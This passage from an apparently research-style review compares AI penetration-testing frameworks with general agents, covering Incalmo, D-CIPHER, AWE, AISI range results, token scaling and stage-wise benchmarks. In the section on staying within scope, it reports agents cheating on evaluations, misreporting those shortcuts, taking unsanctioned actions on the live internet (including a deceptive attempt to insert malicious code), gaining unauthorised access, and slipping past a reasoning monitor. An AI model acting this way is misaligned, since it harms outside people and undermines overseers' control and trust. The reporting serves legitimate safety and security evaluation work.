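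Challita and Parrend tested only part of this design, a loop in which one session reasons, a second acts and a third summarises long output. They had begun to build task-splitting, long-term memory and plan correction, but did not evaluate them. On five easy practice machines, RedTeamLLM's loop got further through the published solution than PentestGPT on three, and a version of PentestGPT got further on the other two. The comparison used RedTeamLLM's best results from five runs.

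The separate reasoning session increased the number of steps completed on four of the five machines. It also reduced the number of tool calls on four machines, by 37% to 68%, but nearly quadrupled it on the other. Since the loop is close to a general agent, these results support thinking before acting more than they support an elaborate framework. The security design would also require a person to approve commands before any offensive action, which would remove much of the automation that Challita and Parrend list as another requirement.

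### Separating planning from execution

In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) found a much larger gap between a model with a framework and the same model without one. They first tested existing systems on simulated networks of many machines. The best was ExpertPromptShell, a general agent with a shell and a prompt written with help from an expert at a leading AI company.

Depending on the model and the network, between 47% and 90% of ExpertPromptShell's commands were irrelevant to the attack. When it attempted something relevant, it often used the wrong command. One run of 108 commands added 54,000 tokens to the context, and a single list of file paths took up more than 30,000 characters. It also had weak control of the machines it entered, often repeating the original attack to run each new command there. This became increasingly unreliable over a chain of several machines.

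Incalmo's planner is a language model that chooses among five tasks: scanning a network, moving to another machine, gaining higher privileges, searching a machine for information and copying data out. It can combine them in short programs, for example to scan every network it has found so far. Ordinary code then carries out each task, using a library of known attacks where necessary, so the model never writes a shell command.

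Three services support the planner and this code. The first is a database that records every machine and service, so when a web server is discovered, the planner can look it up later. The second uses the database's current entries to work out possible routes through the network, and the third maintains reliable connections to the machines that Incalmo has gained access to.

Singer and colleagues built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, including one modelled on the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax. They ran Incalmo and ExpertPromptShell, both with Claude Sonnet 4, five times on each network. Incalmo succeeded on 37 networks and ExpertPromptShell on 3. Incalmo's successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees.

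A network counted as a success if Incalmo reached at least one critical machine or data set in at least one of five attempts. It reached one in all five attempts on 28 networks, but reached every critical target on only 9, even with the attempts combined. Poor planning had become less damaging but remained a problem. Sometimes the planner stopped after its first success, although it could have requested more routes. The three networks where Incalmo failed all required scans from both inside and outside, and the planner did not seem to account for scan results varying with where the scan is run.

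The choice of model made little difference to Incalmo's results. On a subset of ten networks, Incalmo succeeded on six to nine with each of ten models. With the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, it copied the data from every database in the Equifax-like network, where ExpertPromptShell with Sonnet 4 had obtained a single file.

Singer and colleagues then removed parts of the framework to see which ones mattered. The high-level tasks were essential, since none of the ten models succeeded on any of the ten networks when the five tasks were replaced with 19 smaller ones, such as reading a file. Withdrawing the planner's access to the database and the route-finding service had a smaller effect, with each model succeeding on one to five fewer networks.

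They also replaced the ordinary code behind the tasks with language-model agents. Incalmo failed on all three networks they tried when Claude Sonnet 3.5 handled all five tasks as well as the planning, but succeeded on all three when it handled only the movement between machines. These agents had only ten interactions per task, which may have handicapped them. Even so, the results support handing execution to reliable software much more than they support building a team of language models.

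Incalmo also complicates the claim that structure can replace security knowledge, because its task code and attack library contain a great deal of that knowledge, which developers wrote in by hand instead of training it into the weights. The team that built Incalmo also designed the test networks, so the library may suit those networks unusually well. Incalmo handles only known vulnerabilities, and the networks had no defenders. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, and AISI has since tested far stronger general agents, so the gap may well be smaller today.

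### D-CIPHER's planner

*D-CIPHER* (Udeshi, Shao and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of solving capture-the-flag challenges among three kinds of language-model agent. An auto-prompter explores the challenge and writes the opening instructions. A planner then assigns one task at a time to an executor, which begins with an empty history and returns only a summary. The planner can run commands to look around, but it lacks the tools for writing files and analysing programs, so it has to delegate most of the work.

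The table shows the share of 200 university competition challenges solved by each version and by an older single agent from the same research group.

| Version | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full D-CIPHER | 19.0% | 10.5% |
| Without the planner | 14.0% | 9.0% |
| Without the auto-prompter | 22.0% | 9.5% |
| Older single agent | 13.0% | 6.0% |

Without the planner, a single executor had to solve the whole challenge, and the number of solved challenges fell from 38 to 28 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 21 to 18 with GPT-4o. The drop of three with GPT-4o may be chance, because Udeshi and colleagues saw an equally large fall when they lowered that model's temperature, a setting for how much randomness it uses, from 1.0 to 0.95. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the planner also raised the average model cost of a solved challenge from 36 to 52 cents.

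With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, D-CIPHER did worse on this set when it used the auto-prompter, solving 38 challenges instead of 44, though it solved one more of the 40 in Cybench. The drop came mainly from challenges that involve exploiting flaws in compiled programs. In one, a misleading clue led the auto-prompter to direct the other agents to the wrong part of the program. In another, its commands kept failing and it had nothing useful to pass on. Adding an agent can therefore introduce errors, which are especially harmful when every later agent depends on its work.

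### One agent for each kind of weakness

Some developers build frameworks for a single class of target. A survey by He and colleagues finds that these frameworks tend to specialise by recording the state of the attack in a fixed format, supplying expert knowledge, limiting the available actions and using custom checks of success. It concludes that the resulting gains are largely confined to narrow classes of task.

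AWE, a framework for testing web applications, has a separate agent for each of several classes of weakness. One agent tests for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run a script in a visitor's browser. The agent follows a fixed procedure. It finds where the site repeats a user's input and which characters and terms the site filters, and gives this information to the language model. The model proposes inputs that fit those conditions, and AWE tries them in a real browser to check whether a script runs. This gives the model a small, well-defined problem to solve, and AWE does not rely on the model's judgment alone when it reports a weakness.

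*AWE* (Jaswal and Baghel, 2026) compares its system with published results for MAPTA, a broader multi-agent framework, on the 104 XBOW challenges. AWE solved 20 of the 23 cross-site scripting challenges (87%), while MAPTA solved 13. AWE used 1.12 million tokens on the whole set, 98% fewer than MAPTA's 54.9 million, and was 3.6 times as fast on average. It cost $7.73 to run, 64% less than MAPTA's $21.38.

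On the whole set, however, AWE solved 54 challenges and MAPTA 80. About a third of AWE's failures involved weaknesses outside its intended range, and another quarter needed a chain of steps that its agents could not coordinate. AWE also solved fewer challenges than MAPTA in two classes for which it has an agent. These were template injection, in which a site treats a user's input as part of a page template (7 of 13 against 11), and command injection, in which the server runs the input as a command (5 of 11 against 9). Across the seven classes that Jaswal and Baghel compare in detail, the two systems solved the same total, 46 out of 62. AWE's advantage in accuracy is therefore mostly in cross-site scripting, though it also did better on blind database injection, by one challenge out of three.

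The two systems used different backbone models, Claude Sonnet 4 for AWE and GPT-5 for MAPTA, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the design. Jaswal and Baghel consider Sonnet 4 the weaker model, which would make AWE's cross-site scripting result more impressive and could explain part of its overall deficit. AWE also used fewer tokens partly because its range is narrow and it cannot attempt long chains of steps.

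The two systems still complement each other well. A tester who ran both would have solved 89 of the 104 challenges, nine more than with MAPTA alone. Jaswal and Baghel therefore suggest putting specialised agents under a general planner.

### Coordination, engineering and the backbone model

When work is divided among agents, each has less information about what the others have done. In one cryptography challenge, D-CIPHER's executors completed their first tasks, but each new executor had to re-examine its predecessor's files, which eventually led to errors. EnIGMA, a single agent with better tools for reading and editing files, solved the same challenge by improving one script over several attempts. On a different challenge, D-CIPHER succeeded and EnIGMA failed because D-CIPHER's planner passed the important findings from one executor to the next. A summary keeps an agent's input short but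 is useful only if it contains what the next agent needs. RedTeamLLM's summariser sometimes leaves out important information because it has no information about the overall goal.

Frameworks also take a lot of engineering. PentestGPT needed 1,900 lines of code and 740 lines of prompts, VulnBot needed about 3,000 lines of code, and Incalmo needed about 8,000. The work continues after the first version. Incalmo needs new code for each new kind of task, and AWE's assumptions about how websites filter input may fail on an unusual site.

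Additions of this kind do not always help. Peng and colleagues removed the retrieval component from six frameworks and found that three improved significantly. One framework's score rose from 42 to 57. The retrieved documents often did not match the target and led the agent to pursue the wrong kind of attack. They were reliably useful only when they contained tested methods for specific known vulnerabilities. In another experiment, a framework scored about as well with fewer tools as with its full set. Developers therefore have to test whether each addition helps.

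A framework's performance also depends on its backbone model. D-CIPHER solved 19.0% of the university challenges with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 3.0% with Llama 3.1 405B and 2.5% with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Llama often wrote its tool requests in the wrong format, and Gemini requested tools that did not exist. Switching only the executors to the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku reduced the result from 19.0% to 13.0%, no better than the older single agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Incalmo's performance depended much less on the model, probably because its planner chooses from only a few tasks and ordinary code does the rest. VulnBot also did useful work with Llama 3.1 405B, despite that model's poor results in D-CIPHER. Peng and colleagues recommend adapting each framework to its backbone model, which means developers must repeat some of the engineering whenever they change models.

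## The case for a general model with a simple agent loop

Developers who build a framework have to redo some of the engineering whenever they change models. Supporters of general agents think most of that effort is soon wasted. They argue that results depend mainly on how capable the model is and how much computing power it can use on a task, so a strong enough model with a shell will overtake both the fine-tuned specialist and the elaborate framework. Red teams also have less work to do with this approach because they don't need to collect training data or maintain an attack library.

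Much of the evidence comes from AISI, which runs its tests to judge risk and does not recommend a design for red-team tools. AISI describes its scaffold, the program around the model, as simple, and says a stronger one would get more out of the models. AISI did not test a framework running the same model, so its results show how far a general agent can get but not whether a framework would do worse.

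### Seven models on two ranges

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (AISI, March 2026) compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The models worked without human help on a 32-step corporate range, "The Last Ones", and a seven-step industrial range, "Cooling Tower". The Last Ones has about 20 machines in four sub-networks, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

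Each model generation did better than the one before it on the same budget. With 10 million tokens, the average on the corporate range rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, the newest. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and required no particular technical skill from the operator.

No model finished either range. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 corporate steps, but AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole range. AISI has since raised the 14-hour estimate to 20 hours. On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past the third.

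### What log-linear scaling means

AISI found that performance rose log-linearly with the token budget, which means that each doubling of the budget adds about the same amount. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million, so a tenfold increase was worth about 6.2 steps. A line through these two points is:

average steps = 9.8 + 6.2 × log₁₀(tokens / 10 million)

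Each doubling then adds about 1.9 steps, but costs twice as many extra tokens as the doubling before.

| Token budget | Average steps on this line | Extra tokens since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 9.8 | – |
| 20 million | 11.7 | 10 million |
| 40 million | 13.5 | 20 million |
| 80 million | 15.4 | 40 million |
| 160 million | 17.3 | 80 million |

Claude Opus 4.6 would need about 38 billion tokens per run to average all 32 steps, if the line stayed straight that far. AISI puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at $85, so each of these runs would cost about $32,000. A better model is a much cheaper way to make progress. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months after Opus 4.6 came out, averaged 22 steps with 100 million tokens. Opus 4.6 would need about nine times as many tokens to match that, based on the same line.

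AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that extra tokens mostly added to the cost of running older models, because the models lost track of the state of a task, failed to recover from errors and planned poorly over long periods. PentestGPT's task tree and VulnBot's planner were meant to correct these faults. But AISI and Irregular found that models released since November 2025 can make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual test budget. If newer models have fewer of these faults even without a framework, a framework has less to correct.

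AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) adds that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week of work takes billions. A low token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model AISI had tested by then could complete The Last Ones on less than 30 million tokens. Ten separate runs of 10 million tokens would all have failed, even though together they would have used as many tokens as one run of 100 million.

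Which design looks better can also depend on the budget. With more rounds, DeepSeek V3.2 nearly caught up with the specialist PrivEsc-LLM.

Extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by testing whether an exploit runs. But on a health-care benchmark, every model's performance levelled off within its usual token budget. AISI also found that new models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test set. A team that mainly needs one kind of attack should therefore test a new model on that attack before switching.

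### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as often as the version tested in April. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos version also finished Cooling Tower, an industrial range, in 3 of 10 attempts. Two months earlier, AISI had described performance on that range as limited.

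AISI also measures the length of tasks, in human expert time, that the leading models can complete 80% of the time. In February it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both then exceeded that trend. If a framework takes five months to build, general models may be able to handle tasks twice as long by the time it is finished. However, the trend is based on short, self-contained tasks, and only six of AISI's tasks take a human eight hours or more.

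AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, according to Constantin, and expected it to resist models for much longer than it did. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 in model usage per solution, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. Incalmo's developers had to write such tools by hand, so the change is further evidence that general models are taking over work that frameworks used to do.

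Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave the model a head start, so its times and costs may be too favourable. But the improvement also appears in a separate test, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, where the model found and exploited several zero-days (flaws unknown to a product's maker) that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. Its successful runs were also much cheaper, assuming the same price per token.

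Not every new model brings such a large improvement. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 scored only modestly higher than Mythos Preview on tests of skills such as exploit development. AISI's published Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI's models, so they don't show whether Claude Mythos 5.2 or Gemini 4 would do as well. AISI expects to test other companies' models too.

### Defenders, cost and hidden structure

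Nobody was defending any of these ranges, which matters particularly for an approach that relies on large token budgets. An agent can only benefit from 100 million tokens if it can keep trying after it fails, and on a defended network a failed attempt may alert someone who then shuts it out. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that attackers' success fell to between 0% and 55% when an automated defender changed the network's rules during the attack. The company promotes its own security agents, so independent tests would be more convincing.

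AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes an exercise in which agents attacked a staging copy of AISI's own research platform, which had the same detection systems as the real one. Starting with an ordinary researcher's access, one model found a five-step route to other users' data for less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity, while a more advanced one correctly flagged some of it as anomalous. The exercise showed that agents can get past weak monitoring, but it did not test whether a defender who acted on the warnings could have stopped the attack.

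Cost is another objection. A single run may be affordable, but testers often need several, and a low success rate makes each success expensive. Irregular therefore proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten runs cost $85 each and three succeed, each success costs about $283. AISI found that this figure falls as the budget grows, because more runs succeed, and then rises, because the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. A team can look for the lowest point before committing to a large budget.

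The newest results weaken the cost objection. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in every run, so none of its spending went on failed runs. Its median cost of $168 is less than a tenth of the lowest price Peng and colleagues give for a comprehensive human test, although that price also covers work such as agreeing the scope and writing the report. Open-weight models can be even cheaper, but they trail the best closed models by four to seven months on AISI's cyber tests.

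Critics can also question how simple the agent loop is. For its tests with 50 million tokens, AISI added a compaction tool, which, like a framework's memory component, lets a model keep track of more of its history within a fixed context window. Commercial coding agents may contain more structure of this kind, such as planning routines hidden from the user. AISI acknowledges that it cannot say exactly how much the scaffold and the model each contributed to its results. However, newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones with the same type of scaffold, so the scaffold cannot explain the whole improvement. Some structure is evidently still useful, but it is far less than the 8,000 lines of code in Incalmo.

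### Staying within scope

A client's permission covers only certain systems and methods. An agent that leaves this scope carries out an unauthorised attack, even if it does so to finish its task. A person who approves each command can prevent this, but an agent that runs unattended for 15 hours has no such check. This limits how much of an operation a team can safely automate, however capable the model is.

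AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that all five models tested sometimes attempted shortcuts that were outside the task's scope or against its rules. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI used another language model to find these attempts, which may have missed some. More capable models were not consistently better or worse. AISI thinks this is because the behaviour depends heavily on how each developer trains its models. A red team therefore cannot expect the problem to disappear as general models improve.

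The agent's own account is also unreliable. When AISI asked the models about their conduct afterwards, they did not consistently admit to the shortcuts and described them as wrong less than half of the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the shortcut.

Clear instructions reduce cheating, but not enough. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 models the same 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions. With no rule against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% legitimately. The strictest instructions listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. They reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. These results also cast doubt on measurements of task accuracy, since a general agent with internet access may score well by looking up the answer. AISI reads the transcripts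 to make sure that cheating has not inflated its published capability results.

The most serious failures affected people outside the tests. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes 122 evaluation runs of seven models on two ranges. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent used deception to try to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

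Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none. The actions were closely connected, and most came from a single sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so these figures are a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere.

AISI's own choices contributed to the incident. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, and it did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also implied that the task had no solution within its scope. But these factors do not fully explain the incident, because agents also left the scope in some runs where they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended.

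In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during capture-the-flag exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open, and none of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. Anthropic at first treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, but after a longer investigation it concluded that the models were also at fault. It cited biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness, meaning that they pursued the task even when this could cause harm.

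Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic replayed parts of that run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5 was harder to stop, and gave up only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. In a simulated replication, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Such incidents appear to be rare, as Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe as these four.

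Monitoring can replace some of the human supervision that automation removes. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour seen in these incidents. But a separate monitor that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its own incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by October the institute had added live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access and was resuming most of its evaluation work.

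A restrictive framework has an advantage here. Incalmo's planner can choose from only five tasks, none of which involves contacting strangers or publishing software. A general agent can do anything its shell and network connection allow, so the team has to set the limits outside the model, for example by blocking every address the client has not approved.

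## Does accuracy on single tasks add up to a completed operation?

An agent is useful unattended only if it finishes the job, but much of the published evidence concerns single tasks. Developers of specialist models often test one step, as CIPHER's did, or one phase. People who build frameworks or test general agents more often count the machines or networks that a system takes over from start to finish. The specialist with the best step scores would be the best choice for automation if accuracy on steps reliably added up to completed operations. Otherwise, it could lead on every step and still finish fewer operations than another system.

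### Thirty-two steps at 95%

Suppose an operation has 32 steps, as many as AISI's corporate range, and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If the steps are independent and any error ends the run, the agent finishes with probability 0.95³², or about 19%. If the agent can retry each failed step once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.05², or 99.75%. All 32 then succeed with probability 0.9975³², or about 92%.

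The same calculation for other levels of accuracy gives these chances of finishing:

| Accuracy per attempt | No retries | One retry per step | Two retries per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 27% | 77% |
| 90% | 3% | 72% | 97% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% | 99.6% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time but can try it three times finishes more often than one that is right 99% of the time and cannot recover. Without retries, raising accuracy from 95% to 98% only brings the chance of finishing to 52%, much less than a single retry achieves.

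Small gains in single-step accuracy matter more for an agent that never corrects its mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calculates that such an agent has an even chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps if it gets each one right with probability *p*. That is about 14 steps at 95% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 690 at 99.9%. Two models with nearly equal single-step scores may therefore differ several-fold in the length of operation they can complete.

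Assuming that errors are independent can make the estimated completion rate without retries too low and the estimated benefit of retries too high. Suppose an agent gets every step right on 90% of networks but only half the steps right on the other 10%. Its average accuracy is 95%, yet it finishes about 90% of operations, not the 19% that independence implies. Retries would add almost nothing if it repeated the same mistakes on the networks it handles badly. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful starting point, not an established law. It suggests that long runs tend to go either well or disastrously wrong, for reasons that researchers cannot yet reliably predict.

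*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether second attempts help agents find, trigger and fix bugs in real open-source programs. With no limit on cost, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 34.1% of tasks at the first attempt. A second attempt raised the total to only 41.2%, even though the agent received a summary of its first attempt and an explanation of why it had failed. An independent second attempt with the same odds would have raised the total to about 57%. Without that guidance, tasks that failed once overwhelmingly failed again, because the agent tended to repeat similar mistakes.

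An agent also has to notice an error before it can correct it. Shi and colleagues saw agents claim to have fixed a bug without checking. Better checking can help far more than a few points of accuracy. In a study of Linux privilege escalation that He and colleagues include in their survey, Happe and colleagues raised a model's success rate from 33% to 66% by prompting it to reflect on its results.

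Another remedy is to make each step easier. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) splits work into the smallest possible steps so that a model makes fewer errors on each. The method assumes that the steps are already defined, but a large part of a penetration tester's job is working out what to do next.

### Knowledge and execution

The widest gap is between answering questions about security and breaking into a system. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces CTFKnow, a test built from competition write-ups. It has 1,996 multiple-choice questions and the same number of open-ended ones, with nearly the same wording but no answer options. GPT-4o answered 87.8% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and 50.7% of the open-ended ones. Its open-ended accuracy fell from nearly 80% on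 questions from the easiest challenges to about 45% on those from the hardest.

GPT-4 Turbo, the model Ji and colleagues mainly used to attempt actual challenges, scored similarly, recognising the right technique 85.9% of the time and coming up with it 51.9% of the time. With a basic command line, it solved 39 of 100 beginner-friendly challenges. (He and colleagues attribute this result to GPT-4o and give the solve rate as 19.5%, apparently because they divided the 39 by 200.) The questions and the challenges are different sets, so the scores and the solve rate are only roughly comparable.

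The logs of earlier agents help to explain the drop. Some agents wrote a suitable script but could not install the software libraries needed to run it. Others had everything they needed but failed to debug their code. In one cryptography challenge, the agent identified the right mathematical problem but chose a slow method and ran out of time.

Ji and colleagues then built a framework, CTFAgent, that adds retrieval and better tools. With both, GPT-4 Turbo solved 73 of the 100 challenges. It solved 59 with the tools alone and 61 with retrieval alone. Because the tools helped on their own, missing knowledge was not the only problem. The tools alone also improved the model's diagnosis, and the number of challenges in which it at least identified the weakness rose from 48 to 76. These figures come from one run per challenge, so the difference between 59 and 61 means little.

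Newer models are far better at solving challenges. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the best score on Cybench, the professional set, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. The multiple-choice knowledge test could not have measured most of this improvement, because GPT-4o was already close to the maximum score.

### Exploiting a weakness with and without a description

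Even a working attack may depend on information that a tester would normally have to find. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (April 2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a simple 91-line agent loop and 15 real, publicly known vulnerabilities. GPT-4 exploited 13 of them (87%) when it had the published descriptions, but only one (7%) without them. GPT-3.5 and eight open models exploited none even with the descriptions.

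Both GPT-4 figures count a vulnerability as exploited if any of five attempts succeeded. With descriptions, the success rate per attempt was 40%. Five independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once about 92% of the time, which is close to the 87% that Fang and colleagues observed. Retries helped GPT-4 much more than they later helped Claude Opus 4.5 with undescribed bugs. One possible explanation is that an agent that knows the weakness may fail through slips that vary from run to run, whereas one that has searched in the wrong place may well search there again. However, the two tests differ in many other ways, and 15 vulnerabilities is a very small sample.

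Without a description, GPT-4 correctly identified five of the 15 vulnerabilities but exploited only one of those five. Identifying the weakness was evidently not enough, although the drop from 87% to 7% is often taken to mean that finding a weakness is the hard part and exploiting it is easy. The published descriptions probably supplied details that GPT-4 could not work out itself. GPT-4 also took about 21 actions per run without a description and 24 with one, so it did not search longer when it had more to find.

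Current models do much better when they have a description. *CyberGym* (2025) gives an agent a program's source code and a description of one of 1,507 flaws, and the agent must produce an input that triggers the flaw. The best agent in the original tests succeeded on 17.9% of them, according to He and colleagues. Anthropic reports success rates of 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Claude Mythos Preview, with one attempt per task.

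Triggering a flaw usually just crashes the program, and an attacker has to do more to gain control of it. *ExploitGym* tests this further step. Of 898 flaws, Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 (about 17%) and GPT-5.5 for 120 (about 13%). Mythos Preview's 83% on the easier task therefore predicted poorly how often it could turn a known flaw into a working attack.

This gap is narrowing quickly too. In November 2026 OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model trained specifically for security work. The model scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, up from 32.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). It also reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and developed working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier general model, had exploited 166 with the same research harness.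 GPT-6 Cyber is both newer than Sol and trained for security, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of specialisation.

### Finding a bug before fixing it

CyberGym-E2E measures more directly how much worse agents perform without the description. In the easier version, the agent receives an input that triggers a bug, together with the crash log, and only has to write a patch. In the end-to-end version, it receives only the program and has to find a bug, trigger it and fix it without breaking anything else. Finding and triggering the bug are red-team tasks, although patching is defensive.

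Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 82.3% of the patching tasks but only 19.2% of the end-to-end runs, by Shi and colleagues' measure. Agents often found a different bug from the one in the historical record, and Shi and colleagues count this as a success, as a red team would. Some sources, including He and colleagues, give the end-to-end result as 7.6%, which counts only runs where the patch also fixed the recorded bug.

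The table gives the success rates of several models. Opus 4.5 attempted an initial set of 615 tasks, and the newer models attempted an expanded set of 920. Each run had a limit of $10 and 90 minutes, unless marked otherwise in the table.

| Model | Patching only | End to end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.3% | 19.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 37.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 85.8% | 62.6% |
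| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 65.9% |

Patching scores hardly changed between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, while the end-to-end rate more than tripled. Part of the original gap also came from the cost limit, which more than half of Opus 4.5's runs reached. Without that limit, its end-to-end rate rose from 19.2% to 34.1%.

The models in the table are all older than the strongest models of late 2026. On Vals AI's *CyberBench*, a different test of finding and patching bugs, the leading model scored 80.4% in November 2026 and GPT-6 Sol scored 78.0%. The tasks and scoring may differ too much for a direct comparison, but these results give no reason to think finding bugs is still the obstacle it was for Opus 4.5.

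### The stages of a penetration test

*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) breaks a whole web penetration test into stages. Experts wrote reference answers for 12 vulnerable applications. Ordinary tools collected the initial information, and nine models then attempted each later stage, starting from the experts' answer to the previous stage. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to 2025 models such as Claude 3.7.

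| Stage | What the score measures | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering possible weaknesses | Overlap with the experts' list | 0.29 |
| Filtering out those that do not apply | Overlap with the experts' list | 0.55 |
| Choosing what to attack next | Agreement with the experts' priorities | 0.25 |
| Writing the exploit | Share that had the intended effect | 0.26 |
| Repairing faulty code | Share that the model got to run | 0.60 |

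The five scores average 0.39, though He and colleagues report 0.41. Neither average means much, because the overlap between two lists and a success rate measure different things.

About 69% of the models' exploits ran without syntax errors, but only 26% had the intended effect. When code failed with an error message, the models could usually repair it within five tries, but an exploit that ran and achieved nothing gave them much less information for fixing it. The models also tended to judge each weakness separately and overlook that one attack might have to come before another. When Yang and colleagues gave them the correct goal for each step, their average score for choosing the next attack doubled to 0.50.

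Yang and colleagues tested every language-model system end to end with GPT-4o, running each three times per application. PentestGPT succeeded in 39% of runs when people carried out its instructions and in 31% when an agent did. Two autonomous frameworks, VulnBot and PentestAgent, succeeded in 6% and 3% of runs, less often than a conventional scanner with no language model, which succeeded in 11%. The survey's statement that fully autonomous agents stay below 6% is roughly right for these two frameworks, but it leaves out the automated PentestGPT.

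Yang and colleagues also built a simple pipeline that passes the output of each stage to the next. It succeeded in 31% of runs. Multiplying GPT-4o's scores on the first four stages, as with the 32 steps above, would give less than 2%. An attacker needs only one working route, so a run can succeed even if it misses half of the weaknesses, as long as the other half includes a way in.

VulnBot and PentestAgent did far worse than the pipeline when using the same model, so the connections between stages matter as well. On one application, every system's first attack exposed source code that revealed a hidden page. The pipeline added the page to its list of weaknesses. PentestGPT turned to it only after other attacks had failed, and PentestAgent never did.

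The pipeline also let Yang and colleagues measure how much each stage limited the whole test. When they replaced GPT-4o's list of possible weaknesses with the experts' list, the success rate rose from 31% to 50%. Adding the experts' filtering raised it only to 53%, a difference of one run in 36. Then adding the experts' choice of attacks raised it to 67%. Improving only the model's filtering would therefore have raised that stage's score but hardly increased the number of completed tests.

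### Which single-task scores predict automation

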